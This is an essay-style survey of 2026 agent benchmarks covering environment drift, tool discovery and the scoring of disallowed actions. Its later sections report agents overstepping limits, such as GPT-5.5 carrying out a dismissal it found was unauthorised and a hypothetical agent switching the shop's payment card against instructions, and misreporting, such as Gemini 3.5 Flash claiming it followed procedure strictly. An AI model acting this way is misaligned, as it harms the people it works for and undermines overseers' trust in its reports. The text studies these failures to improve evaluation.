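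*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, which is designed to prevent this. ProEvolve represents the environment as a graph. Each node is a kind of information, such as an order number or a delivery date, and each edge is a relation or tool that leads from one node to another. The builder changes the graph first. A language model then updates the data, tools and schemas (the definitions of what each record contains) to match, and tests check the result.

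ProEvolve makes three kinds of change. *Completion* adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, along with the records and tools it needs. *Saturation* adds shortcuts, such as a single tool that retrieves a customer's purchase history, which previously took several steps. *Deprecation* removes tools or access but keeps an alternative where a task requires one. ProEvolve applied the three changes in turn to an online shop and repeated this sequence 50 times. This produced 3,000 tasks and 200 versions of the shop, counting the starting version in each sequence.

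GPT-5 met 56% of the requirements in the starting version, 65% after completion, 77% after saturation and 45% after deprecation. After deprecation, it made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the starting version, because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed.

ProEvolve draws new tasks for every version, so these comparisons don't show what the same agent would have done had only the environment differed, although Li and colleagues call them counterfactual. The last version also contains all three changes, so comparing it with the starting version, as the researchers do, doesn't isolate the effect of deprecation. In that comparison, Qwen3-235B lost the most, 22 points, and GPT-5 lost 11. Relative to the version just before deprecation, GPT-5 lost the most, 32 points, and Qwen3-235B lost 10.

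These agents also hadn't worked in the earlier versions, so they had no experience to revise. A further experiment tested adaptation more directly by giving them records of work in a previous version. Most then made fewer tool calls but were no more successful, and some did worse, apparently because the records described tools that had since changed.

### Whether a drop shows poor adaptation

A changed task may be harder even for an agent that knows about the change from the start. If the second supplier accepts orders only by email, for example, the agent has more to do. AGNI partly accounts for this extra difficulty with a disclosed condition, in which the agent is told what has changed. On Endless Terminals, disclosure closed roughly 22 points of the 30.7-point average gap. The remaining 9 or so may reflect harder tasks.

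Disclosure, like other kinds of help, also saves the agent some steps. This probably matters little here, because the models that adapted best used only about two extra turns on changed tasks, out of a limit of 32.

Step limits may matter a great deal in other benchmarks. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered websites so that some buttons needed a double click. Eight models passed an average of 53.9% of checkpoints on the normal sites, 26.2% on the altered ones, and 31.3% when the page explained the new rule, so the notice recovered only 18% of the loss. The agents had at most 100 steps, and they used an average of 62 on the normal sites and 91 on the altered ones without a notice, so many must have run out. People passed every checkpoint in about eight steps. Some of the models' loss therefore comes from how many steps they take to operate websites, which would leave them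 few to spare for any complication. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also found that hints about failures raised success rates, by 1.5 to 20.8 points, but did not restore them to their original levels.

A change can also make a task easier. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game sometimes teleports the agent to another square, and GPT-5.2 won almost every game when this happened every ten steps. Each setting had only five episodes, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A sudden move could reduce how much an agent has to explore, so agents that score as well after such a change as before it may not have adapted.

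The most useful control would be a *fresh start*, in which another copy of the agent begins in the changed environment with no experience of the old one. Suppose an agent completes 90% of bicycle-shop tasks when nothing changes and 70% when a supplier's rules change partway through. If a fresh copy that starts when the rules change, with the same stock and budget, completes 75%, the new rules account for 15 points of the drop, and having worked under the old rules accounts for the other 5. Wang and colleagues' rerun without drift keeps the old rule throughout, so it can't show whether the new rule is harder to learn.

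Two further checks address smaller problems. One is to make an irrelevant change of similar size, to show whether any change at all disturbs the agent. The other is to keep the rest of the task identical. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing one control on a web page with another version and leaving the instructions and success conditions unchanged.

AGNI's reliance on GPT-5.5 introduces other biases. It discards any task, original or changed, that GPT-5.5 never solved, which favors GPT-5.5. It also aims its changes at GPT-5.5's habits, which could work against that model. The changes do affect other models' strategies, since agents encountered the altered component in over 90% of runs.

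The choice of evaluation pairs may be unfair to GPT-5.4-mini. Singh and colleagues chose pairs of low, medium and high difficulty, using GPT-5.4-mini and another model to estimate how much each change reduced success. Including pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini had done badly could exaggerate how much the changes reduced its success, so its fall behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash is weaker evidence than it looks. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 doesn't have this problem.

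### How realistic the changes are

GPT-5.5 also judged whether AGNI's changes could plausibly happen in practice, though it had invented them itself. It gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5, but only 27 of the 345 received a 5, the score for documented or widely recognised failures. AdaExploreBench has better evidence of plausibility, because three people reviewed 40 of its episodes. They rated the replaced factors 4.56 out of 5 on average and the reversals 4.09. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives websites six different interfaces, most of them modelled on past eras of web design. Those changes did happen, but over decades, and a working agent is more likely to encounter a site's next redesign than a design from twenty years ago.

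Even realistic examples wouldn't show how often changes break the old solution. AGNI discards every change that leaves the old solution working, as many ordinary software updates do. GPT-5.5's 22.5-point gap is therefore how much its success rate drops when the old solution breaks. If that happened in one task out of ten, the model's overall success rate would fall from 97.0% to about 94.8%.

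## Whether finding a tool is a different ability from using one

When a change disables an agent's usual tool, the agent needs another way to do the job. In the bicycle shop, it might search a catalogue of a thousand documented tools for one that checks delivery dates, experiment with an undocumented tool to learn what it does, or write a short script that checks every open order each morning. All three count as tool discovery, but an agent that writes good search queries may be poor at experiments, and neither skill would lead it to write a script unprompted.

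Finding a tool is easy to confuse with using it correctly. A better catalogue would help an agent that never found the delivery tool, but not one that found it and entered the wrong date.

### Searching a large catalogue

*PlanBench-XL* has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, too many to list in an agent's instructions. Each tool turns some kinds of information into others, such as an order number into a refund status. The agent searches for tools, up to 30 at a time, and can call any tool it has retrieved so far. The shortest solutions take five to nine calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

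Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%, while five of the ten models solved under 4%. Models whose searches found more kinds of information generally did better (*r* = 0.90), but searching well wasn't enough to solve the tasks. Llama-3.3-70B found nearly as many kinds of information per task as GPT-5.4, 19.2 against 20.7, yet it solved only 19.0% of the tasks.

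The researchers then examined the calls in failed runs that brought the agent no closer to an answer. Before 78.0% of those calls, the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have helped. Agents mostly called tools from their latest searches, even when an earlier search had returned a more useful one. The usual problem was therefore choosing among the retrieved tools. However, the 78.0% is a share of calls rather than runs, so an agent that makes 40 of these calls after one mistake is counted 40 times. Some people would also consider choosing the right tool from a long list part of finding it.

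In the harder mode, the environment replaces some useful tools with broken or misleading ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and to 11.4% when that was the longest route. Tools that failed silently, such as one that returned "tuna" as a refund status, did the most damage. Agents fed such values into later calls 42.2% of the time, but never did so with an explicit error message.

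*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) measures finding tools and calling them separately. In its 258 scenarios, a simulated user sends pictures, such as product photos, and the agent has to search a set of 511 tools for the ones it needs to act on them. The table shows the share of the tools in a reference solution that the agent's searches found, the share it called, and how often it passed.

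| Model | Expected tools surfaced | Expected tools called | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 81.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9% | 80.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 80.0% | 72.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6% | 71.5% | 35.3% |
| GLM 4.6V | 70.4% | 66.9% | 19.0% |

Opus and Sonnet found almost the same share of the tools, but Opus's pass rate on the scenarios was 15 percentage points higher, so discovery doesn't explain the gap. In 53% of Opus's failures, it followed the right steps but got a fact wrong, usually by misreading a picture.

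Finding tools does not appear to be the main obstacle for either model. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 511 tools with smaller sets, down to 30 broad tools that do the same jobs, success rates changed little. If finding tools had been the main obstacle, the smaller catalogue should have helped, unless the broader tools were harder to use. This is better evidence than a high chance of finding each tool, because a scenario may need several. If it needs five and an agent has an independent 88% chance of finding each, the agent finds all five only 53% of the time.

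On other tasks, having to search for tools can lower agents' scores a great deal. In *SING*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 7,471 working tools from 779 servers, each a bundle of related tools. They compared agents that were given the right server for each task with agents that had to search the whole collection. On the MCP-Atlas benchmark, agents passed 65.2% of tasks with the right server and 40.2% with the better of two search methods. On MCP-Universe, however, they did better when searching, passing 45.1% of tasks compared with 40.3% with the right server.

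In the assisted condition, where the agent is given the right server, it recovered 25 points on one benchmark and none on the other. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) notes that MCP-Atlas tasks often involve several servers. This gives an agent more chances to miss something it needs. An agent that searches may also find a substitute that works as well as the expected tool. How much discovery limits an agent therefore depends on the tasks as well as the agent.

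### When other people hold the tools

In a company, the tool an agent needs may belong to someone in another role. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) built an environment called Incognita to test this. They ran 18 retail tasks from τ-bench in three versions each. In one version, the agent has all the tools. In another, a single assistant has them, and the agent knows what that assistant can do. In the hardest version, six participants share the tools, and none announces what it can do.

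Four OpenAI models attempted each version of each task three times. Average success was 83% with direct access, 74% with the single assistant and 45% with six participants. Going from the single assistant to six participants lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by 63 points and GPT-5.4's by 30. The rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each fell by 11 points, which could be chance with only 18 tasks.

Finding the right participants was again easier than getting them to act. Every model contacted at least 62% of the participants it needed, but the share that acted ranged from 27% for GPT-5.2 to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 94 of the 118 failed runs, the agent never tried to change the database.

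This doesn't prove that the agents asked badly, because GPT-5.5 played the participants and Hsu and Lu can't distinguish a poor request from a poor reply. The participants also never refer the agent to one another, as colleagues normally would, so some of the drop comes from an artificial rule. Hsu and Lu suggest adding a version that lists what each participant can do. If success stayed low with the list, the difficulty would be dealing with six participants rather than finding the right one.

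### Inferring what an undocumented tool does

An agent can see that an undocumented tool exists but has to call it to learn what it does. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly every other clue. Its simulated computer has 28 tools for jobs such as listing files and testing network connections. A tool normally called `list_dir` might appear as `fn_efc8`, with an input called `arg_0` and randomly named output fields. The words for success and failure are also random. If the agent supplies the wrong inputs, an error message lists the ones the tool expects.

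An episode consists of five tasks with up to 100 actions each, and the agent can reuse in later tasks what it learned in earlier ones. The researchers also test three further difficulties, separately and together:

- **Reassigned names:** between tasks, seven of the 28 tools exchange names.
- **Random failures:** 15% of valid calls time out.
- **Time windows:** after a certain command, the agent must finish within ten actions or start that sequence again.

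They ran 15 models on 20 episodes per condition. An episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks.

| Condition | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled, reassigned names | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Scrambled, random failures | 26% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
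| Scrambled, time windows | 19% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Scrambled, all three difficulties | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Results varied widely around the 32% average. Three models completed every scrambled episode, three completed 45% to 60%, and the other nine completed 10% or less. The strongest models can work out what undocumented tools do, even without clues from the tools' names.

The three difficulties lowered completion rates far more together than separately. Sonnet 5 would have completed 70% of episodes with all three if their effects were independent, but it completed none. A likely reason is that rediscovering a renamed tool can take more than the ten actions allowed in a time window. The all-or-nothing score also exaggerates the drop. In the hardest condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed only a quarter of the episodes but solved an average of 4.05 of the five tasks.

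The scores also reflect persistence. GPT-5.4 completed only 10% of the scrambled episodes, and in every failure it ended the episode early rather than running out of actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate fell from 100% to 55% at low reasoning effort, and it also quit early in every episode it failed at that setting.

Toh and colleagues argue that even the best agents miss an efficient way to recover when names change. Suppose `fn_a` used to list files, `fn_b` read them and `fn_c` tested the network. After the change, the agent calls `fn_a` to list files, but `fn_a` now reads a file. Since `fn_b` used to do that, the agent should try `fn_b` next. If `fn_b` now tests the network, as `fn_c` used to, the agent should try `fn_c`, which now lists files.

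In the benchmark, seven tools exchange names in one such loop, so tracing it takes at most six extra calls. A task requires four tools, and the expected cost is

$$\left(1-\binom{21}{4}\Big/\binom{28}{4}\right)\times 6 = 0.708 \times 6 \approx 4.25 \text{ calls}.$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the four tools has moved. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 5.6 times this many extra actions, and Sonnet 5 took 7.5 times this many. Gemini tried the next name in the chain within three actions in 11.0% of the cases where it could have, close to the 10.8% expected from random choice.

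The comparison is harsh because the 4.25 assumes that the agent has identified all 28 tools before the first change, while these two models had identified about 21 or 22 on average. The models were also not told that names move in loops, which seldom happens in ordinary software updates. The result shows that the agents missed a pattern in this puzzle, but it is weaker evidence about how they would handle a real update.

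*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) removes clues more selectively. It distinguishes tools that merely lack documentation from tools that are hard to describe fully, such as search engines. In its tests of missing documentation, the agent tries the tools, and a language model writes instructions from the results. GPT-5 reached 80% accuracy this way when it started with only meaningless function names. When it had real descriptions but no information about the inputs, it initially scored zero because it kept calling the tools without inputs. With the new instructions it scored 86%, compared with 95% with the original documentation.

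Learning from experience worked much less well in chess, where GPT-5 had to choose among chess programs of different strengths. It picked the strongest 24.9% of the time without labels, 29.1% after learning from earlier games, and every time with accurate labels. One call is often enough to learn what a simple function does, but judging a chess program's strength takes many moves. Tests in which one call shows what a tool does therefore probably overstate how well an agent would learn to use an unfamiliar search engine. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

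### Making a tool unprompted

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents a game in which making a tool is optional. The agent has to open *n* locked doors. Each time it examines a door, it gets a shard of one of a few types and the key to a random door, which may be a key it already has. One particular pair of shard types combines into a machine that produces the key to any door the agent uses it on. The agent can keep examining doors until it has every key, or build the machine. The instructions list "combine" as a possible action but don't mention a machine.

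The researchers divide success into parts:

- *Curiosity*, $C = \Pr(\text{hold})$, is the chance that the agent ever holds both of the right shards.
- *Recognition*, $R = \Pr(\text{build} \mid \text{hold})$, is the chance that an agent holding them builds the machine.
- *Efficiency*, $E = \Pr(\text{win} \mid \text{build})$, is the chance that an agent with the machine opens every door in time.
- *Grind*, $G = \Pr(\text{win and no build})$, is the chance of winning without the machine.

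Every win happens either with the machine or without it, so the overall success rate is

$$S = \Pr(\text{win and build}) + \Pr(\text{win and no build}).$$

An agent can't build the machine without holding the shards, so the chance of building it is $C \times R$. Multiplying by $E$ gives the chance of building it and winning, and therefore

$$S = CRE + G.$$

This is true by definition, but it helps show what a success rate can hide. Suppose an agent has $C = 0.9$, $R = 0.6$ and $E = 0.95$, and wins 80% of the games in which it doesn't build. It builds in 54% of games, so its success rate is 0.513 + 0.368 = 88%. If $R$ falls to 0.2, the success rate is still 83%. The agent is now a third as likely to build the machine when it could, but a benchmark that records only wins would show a drop of about five percentage points.

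For the choice to mean anything, grinding has to be possible but risky, and the researchers use the action budget to make it so. An agent with $k$ of the $n$ keys has a chance of $(n-k)/n$ that the next key is new, so it needs $n/(n-k)$ examinations on average to find one. Adding these up from no keys to $n-1$ gives $nH_n$, where $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. The agent then needs $n$ more actions to use the keys. The budget is 1.2 times the total, rounded down:

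$$B = \lfloor 1.2\,(nH_n + n) \rfloor.$$

With ten doors, $nH_n$ is 29.3, the total is 39.3, and the budget is 47 actions. An agent that only grinds needs ten actions to use its keys, leaving 37 examinations and an 80.9% chance of finding every key. Building is safer. Four types of shard give six pairs to try, and producing and using ten keys takes 20 actions, so at least 21 examinations remain for finding all four types, which is enough 99.1% of the time.

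Ten models played 180 games each, 20 for each combination of 9, 10 or 11 doors and two, three or four shard types. Larger models generally won more often. But Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5-27B built it less often than Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers attribute this to differences in recognition, since curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size.

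The evidence that recognition falls with model size is limited. The main charts leave out four of the ten models, Qwen3.5-2B and all three from the Qwen2.5 family, because these models built the machine too rarely to estimate their efficiency reliably. The trend is therefore based on three Claude models and three Qwen3.5 models. Qwen3.5-2B is the smallest in its family but seldom built the machine, so larger models don't always build it less often. The researchers also turned off reasoning for the Qwen3.5 models, and the ScrambleToolBench results suggest that reasoning can greatly affect how long an agent explores.

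Grinding may also be a sensible choice. The calculation that favours building applies when the agent knows that some pair of shards makes a useful machine. Otherwise, the agent is choosing between an 80.9% chance of winning and combinations that might do nothing.

A second experiment helps separate ability from inclination. The agent must do long division and has 4 to 20 tools available, each with a single-letter name. One of them returns the answer, and the rest return "no result". The agent doesn't have to make any tools, so this tests whether it tries unfamiliar ones without being told to. Each model again had 180 runs, and reasoning was off for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

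Among Qwen3.5 models, the rate of finding the useful tool fell from 29% for the 2B model to 2% for the 27B model, while overall success rose from 46% to 88%. The 27B model solved 157 of the 180 problems by hand, so it had little need for a tool. Qwen3-32B did worse because it found the tool only 6% of the time and solved no problems by hand.

The researchers then told the models that exactly one tool could solve the problem, without saying which. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of finding it rose from 2% to 60%, and Qwen3-32B's from 6% to 85%. Both models could search for the tool but seldom did so unless they were told that one existed.

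### Whether one ability explains all three

If retrieving, inferring and making tools all depended on one ability, models good at one would tend to be good at the others. Few models have been tested on more than one of these benchmarks. The table compares those that have, using tasks solved in *PlanBench-XL*, expected tools surfaced in MM-ToolSandBox, and scrambled episodes completed in ScrambleToolBench without the extra difficulties.

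| Model | Tasks solved with a searchable catalogue | Expected tools surfaced | Scrambled episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | – | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | – | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 86.8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.1% | – | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 86.9% | 60% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on tasks with a catalogue, but their scores on scrambled tools differ by 90 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 find the same share of documented tools, yet Sonnet completes six times as many episodes with scrambled tools. Retrieval scores are therefore poor predictors of how well a model learns undocumented tools, at least among these few models.

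The way a model fails seems more consistent across the two tests than its score. GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failed catalogue runs by saying it couldn't find the answer, although the instructions said every task was solvable, and it also quit early on scrambled tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept going in both tests, which helped with scrambled tools. With the catalogue, it made about ten searches for every tool call, and 90.8% of its failures ended with it still searching. Some of the apparent difference in discovery ability may come from when each model gives up.

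Tool-making is harder to compare. Klein-Seetharaman et al. and Ma et al. both tested Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model passed three times as many picture-based scenarios (34.9% against 11.6%) but built the machine less often. This suggests separate abilities, but Ma et al. ran the models with reasoning turned on.

A better test would give the same agents four matched versions of one task. In the bicycle shop, the first version would supply the tool for checking orders with full instructions. In the others, the tool would be in a catalogue of a thousand, in plain view without a label, or missing, in which case the agent could write its own. The drop in score from the first version to each of the others would measure one kind of discovery, with the skill of using the tool held constant. None of these benchmarks includes all four versions.

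### What meaningless names test

Models complete 93% of episodes when the tools have their usual names, but much of that success may come from knowing what a command called `list_dir` normally does. Scrambling the name to `fn_efc8` prevents an agent from relying on that knowledge.

But scrambling also removes clues that people use when they meet an unfamiliar tool, such as readable output, and it burdens the agent's memory with dozens of arbitrary labels. Toh and colleagues themselves call scrambling a worst case.

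Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues found that labels can determine the result. They had Claude Opus play 40 identical games under each of three naming schemes. It won 26 with single letters, 24 with pronounceable nonsense words and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r". It lost track of what it was holding when the labels were random strings, and it responded to the nonsense words by inventing a fantasy game with hints and objects that didn't exist.

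ScrambleToolBench uses short random strings as tool names. Three models completed every scrambled episode, so these names don't make a task impossible, but some of the other 12 models may have understood the tools and confused their names. A high score with scrambled names is therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn from a tool's behaviour, while a low score could have several causes.

A common problem with real tools is a name that is plausible but wrong. A tool called `cancel_order`, for example, might only send the supplier a request to cancel. In Xu and colleagues' tests, false tool descriptions were especially damaging. Even a perfect score on a test with scrambled names like `fn_efc8` can't show whether an agent would rely too much on a name like `cancel_order`. Running the same tasks with accurate, random and misleading names would test how agents handle both uninformative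 and misleading names.

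## How disallowed behaviour is specified and scored

An agent that is good at finding workarounds will sometimes find one that its instructions forbid. Suppose the bicycle shop's bank declines its card. The agent could still get the brake pads by switching the shop's payment details to the owner's personal card, although the task says to leave those details alone. That would be a *disallowed action*, one that the benchmark's rules forbid whether or not it helps complete the task. The benchmark's designer has to decide how the agent learns of a rule, whether anything stops the agent from breaking it, and how breaking it affects the score.

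### Blocked, forbidden and implied limits

The designer can *block* changes to the payment details by making the environment reject them. The designer can also *forbid* these changes in the instructions but leave the payment page working. A third option is to *imply* the limit by leaving payment out of the instructions and putting a note in the shop's files that only the owner changes the card.

Blocking a forbidden action tests how well the agent replans after a refusal, but it reveals little about restraint, because the payment details end up the same whether the agent left them alone or tried five times to change them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks that stop forbidden tool calls. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the checks raised the success rate and increased the ratio of pass^5 to pass^1 from 0.51 to 0.67. A violation in those tasks usually corrupts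 the database and so fails the task, whereas an agent that gets a refusal can try something else. A company should welcome that improvement, but it doesn't mean that the agent has become better at holding back.

Testers can recover some of the missing information by counting blocked attempts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) counts a forbidden call as a violation even if the tool rejects it, which is better for measuring what an agent is inclined to do. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) logs rejected requests but counts only changes that took effect, which is better for measuring harm. But an attempt is evidence of poor restraint only if the agent knew the rule. An agent that tries once and stops when refused may have done nothing wrong, since people often discover limits the same way.

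A rule against an action tests an agent's restraint only if the agent could have broken it. If the harness never offers a payment tool, every agent will obey a rule against making payments. Banerjee and colleagues therefore check whether an agent can reach each forbidden tool somewhere in the task's business domain. A particular agent may still have taken a route on which the tool never appeared.

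The agent must also be able to learn the rule from the instructions or the files. Otherwise it can only guess, and its score will depend on how closely its guesses match what the designer intended. Even a fair implied limit tests more than restraint, because the agent has to find the rule and see that it applies before it can hold back. An assisted rerun with the rule in the instructions can separate these steps. If the agent then leaves the card alone, it probably overlooked the rule the first time.

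### Four scores for the same run

Suppose the instructions do forbid changing the payment details. One agent switches the shop to the owner's card, orders the pads and gets them by Thursday. Another tells the owner about the declined card and stops. The table shows the scores for both runs, with one point for completing the task.

| Scoring rule | Changes the card and gets the pads | Tells the owner and stops |
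|---|---|---|
| Ignore the violation | 1 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.4 for the violation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fail the run | 0 | 0 |
| Report success and compliance separately | Success 1, compliance 0 | Success 0, compliance 1 |

Ignoring violations in the score makes sense when a benchmark measures what an agent can do. A safety researcher measuring how much damage a model could cause needs a score that doesn't fall when the model breaks rules. Sometimes the success check also catches most violations. In two sets of runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in the other, since a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state.

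A successful run can still break a rule. The paper cites another set of runs on the same airline tasks in which 17 of 98 successes did so. On AgentDojo, a different agent benchmark, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. In 26 of those 71, the call that broke the policy made the change the user had requested, so the success check rewarded the violation.

Subtracting points for violations lets a designer treat a misfiled email as less serious than an emptied bank account. It also lets scores still distinguish between runs when nearly all of them contain a minor breach. But the size of the penalty is hard to choose. With a penalty of 0.4, an agent that completes every task by breaking a rule averages 0.6, while one that never breaks a rule and completes half the tasks averages 0.5. A penalty of 0.6 would reverse their order, and the designer may have little basis for choosing between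 the two penalties.

Failing a run for disallowed behaviour makes compliance part of the job. Banerjee and colleagues do this by requiring a run to pass every check. An owner who can't undo an unauthorised payment will probably want this score. But it gives the same zero to an agent that changed the card and an agent that told the owner, although any owner would prefer the latter.

Reporting the results separately preserves that difference. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives formulas for the rates a benchmark can publish. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $P_i$ be 1 if it complies with the policy. Over $N$ tasks,

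$$\text{completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i, \qquad \text{compliance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i, \qquad \text{completion under policy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i P_i.$$

When a violation fails the run, the average score is the share of tasks the agent completes without a violation. This share can't be calculated from the completion and compliance rates alone. An agent with 80% completion and 80% compliance could achieve both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of tasks.

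Agents can complete far more tasks than they complete safely. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and harness on workplace tasks with built-in risks. The agents completed 93.7% of runs, but 70.65% of the completed runs were unsafe, so about 27.5% of all runs were both complete and safe. The cases were designed to induce unsafe behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work.

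A compliance rate on its own is just as misleading, because an agent that does nothing gets 100%. In *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026), 28 of 44 runs contained no forbidden attempt of the kinds the monitor covered, but only 10 of those 28 completed the task. On CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with explicit prohibitions, 16 systems obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials and met every requirement in 66.8%, so in about a quarter of trials the agent obeyed the prohibitions but missed another requirement.

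Benchmark designers can rank agents by completion under policy and report the other two rates beside it. This addresses the usual objection to separate reporting, that several numbers don't produce a ranking and developers can advertise whichever looks best. All three rates come from the same runs, so reporting them requires no extra runs.

### Required and prohibited outcomes

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) detects violations by checking for prohibited outcomes written out in advance. Its 65 tasks take place in simulated companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short, such as dealing with the day's unread email, and the handbook determines what the agent may do. Details such as spending thresholds and approvers' names change from task to task, so an agent can't rely on a handbook it has seen before. Programs check 824 criteria, 592 for outcomes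 the handbook requires and 232 for outcomes it prohibits.

In one task, the agent must work out which departing employees need an exit interview and schedule those interviews. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286. The mailbox must still hold its original seven messages, and the employees' records must keep their original values. Exact counts catch many side effects that nobody thought to list, such as a fourth interview. They can also penalise caution because an agent that emailed a colleague to confirm a date would probably fail the mailbox check.

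A run passes only if it meets every criterion. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort had the best score, 36.2%. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46% and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%, so Opus 4.8 failed by just one criterion much more often, though the two models' strict scores were nearly equal. The lenient score isn't necessarily fairer, because Panavas and colleagues report that the missed criterion is often an approval or a hold, which may matter more than the rest of the job.

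Their examples also show that agents reach a prohibited outcome in different ways. One handbook allows the HR assistant to start an involuntary dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss someone, and GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it showed a clear failure of restraint by searching for the authorisation, finding none and going ahead anyway.

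In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a lab result one day past its expiry. The handbook prohibited such requests, but the agent had never opened the lab file. It then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. More restraint wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't know the result had expired. The 232 prohibitions therefore measure carefulness as well as restraint, and a developer would have to read the transcripts to tell which an agent lacks.

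### Comparing the system before and after

No list of prohibitions can cover everything an agent might do wrong. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) instead lists the expected changes and treats every other change as a violation. Its 224 tasks use working copies of the business services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The benchmark compares snapshots of every database table from before and after the run to find which records the agent added, deleted or altered.

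Call the set of all these differences $\Delta S$. For each task, $A$ is the list of required changes and $F$ is a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A run is clean only if

$$\Delta S \setminus \text{cover}(A, F) = \varnothing,$$

which means that no difference remains after removing those that $A$ and $F$ account for. A run that isn't clean scores zero. If an agent makes eight of ten required changes and also deletes an unrelated file, it gets 0 out of 10.

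For the brake pads, the expected differences might be one cancelled order and one new order. An agent that changed the payment card would fail even if the designer had never thought of that. But the designer has to anticipate every legitimate change, because an agent that adds a helpful note to the supplier's record would otherwise also get zero.

Nine models from 2025 scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100. Unfinished work and side effects both lower the score, so the scores don't measure how often the agents did damage.

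Agent-Diff's score depends only on the snapshots, not the steps between them, so it misses violations that leave no trace in the final state and those visible only in the wording of a message.

| What the agent does | Whether the snapshots reveal it | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the card, places the order and switches it back | No, unless the order records the card | The log of tool calls |
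| Opens the file of staff wages without permission | No | The log of tool calls |
| Mentions one customer's debt in a required email to another | Only if the check covers the whole text | Reading the email |
| Promises a repair date before the owner approves it | Only if the check compares times | Reading the messages in order |

Checks on a log of calls can also miss errors. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' runs, the agent made a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and the order of its calls passed their checks, and only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, revealed the duplicate. Their benchmark checks both the call log and the final state. It also checks whether any call contains another customer's identifiers, which catches some unauthorised reading.

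A person or a model has to read what the agent wrote to judge whether a polite refusal gives away the secret it was meant to protect, because a snapshot or a log isn't enough to determine this.

### Limits on an ordinary workday

Barres and colleagues built CoworkerBench largely around limits of this kind. Each of its 100 tasks is a workday in a simulated organisation, and the tasks cover 60 occupations. The agent starts with a folder of standing material but no assignment, and work is already waiting or arrives by email, chat and calendar. Language models play the 482 coworkers. The work is meant to be easy, so that most of the difficulty comes from dealing with the coworkers. Of the 566 checks, 28.6% require the agent to refrain from something, and the rest require it to act.

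In one task, the agent is a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and an advertiser writes to ask whether the show will still air. The agent may not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. Penalising the agent for offering one too early is fair only if the check meets five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | In the advertiser task |
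|---|---|---|
| Knowable | The agent could have learned of the expectation | The advertiser's contract is in the agent's files |
| Achievable | The agent could have met it from the starting state | It can say that the show is off and that the sales manager will call |
| Discriminating | The check fails the conduct it names and passes acceptable conduct | Naming a replacement time fails, however hedged, but saying the show is at risk passes |
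| Posed | The run put the agent in the situation | The advertiser's question arrived |
| Decidable | The record can settle the matter | The grader can quote the agent's emails |

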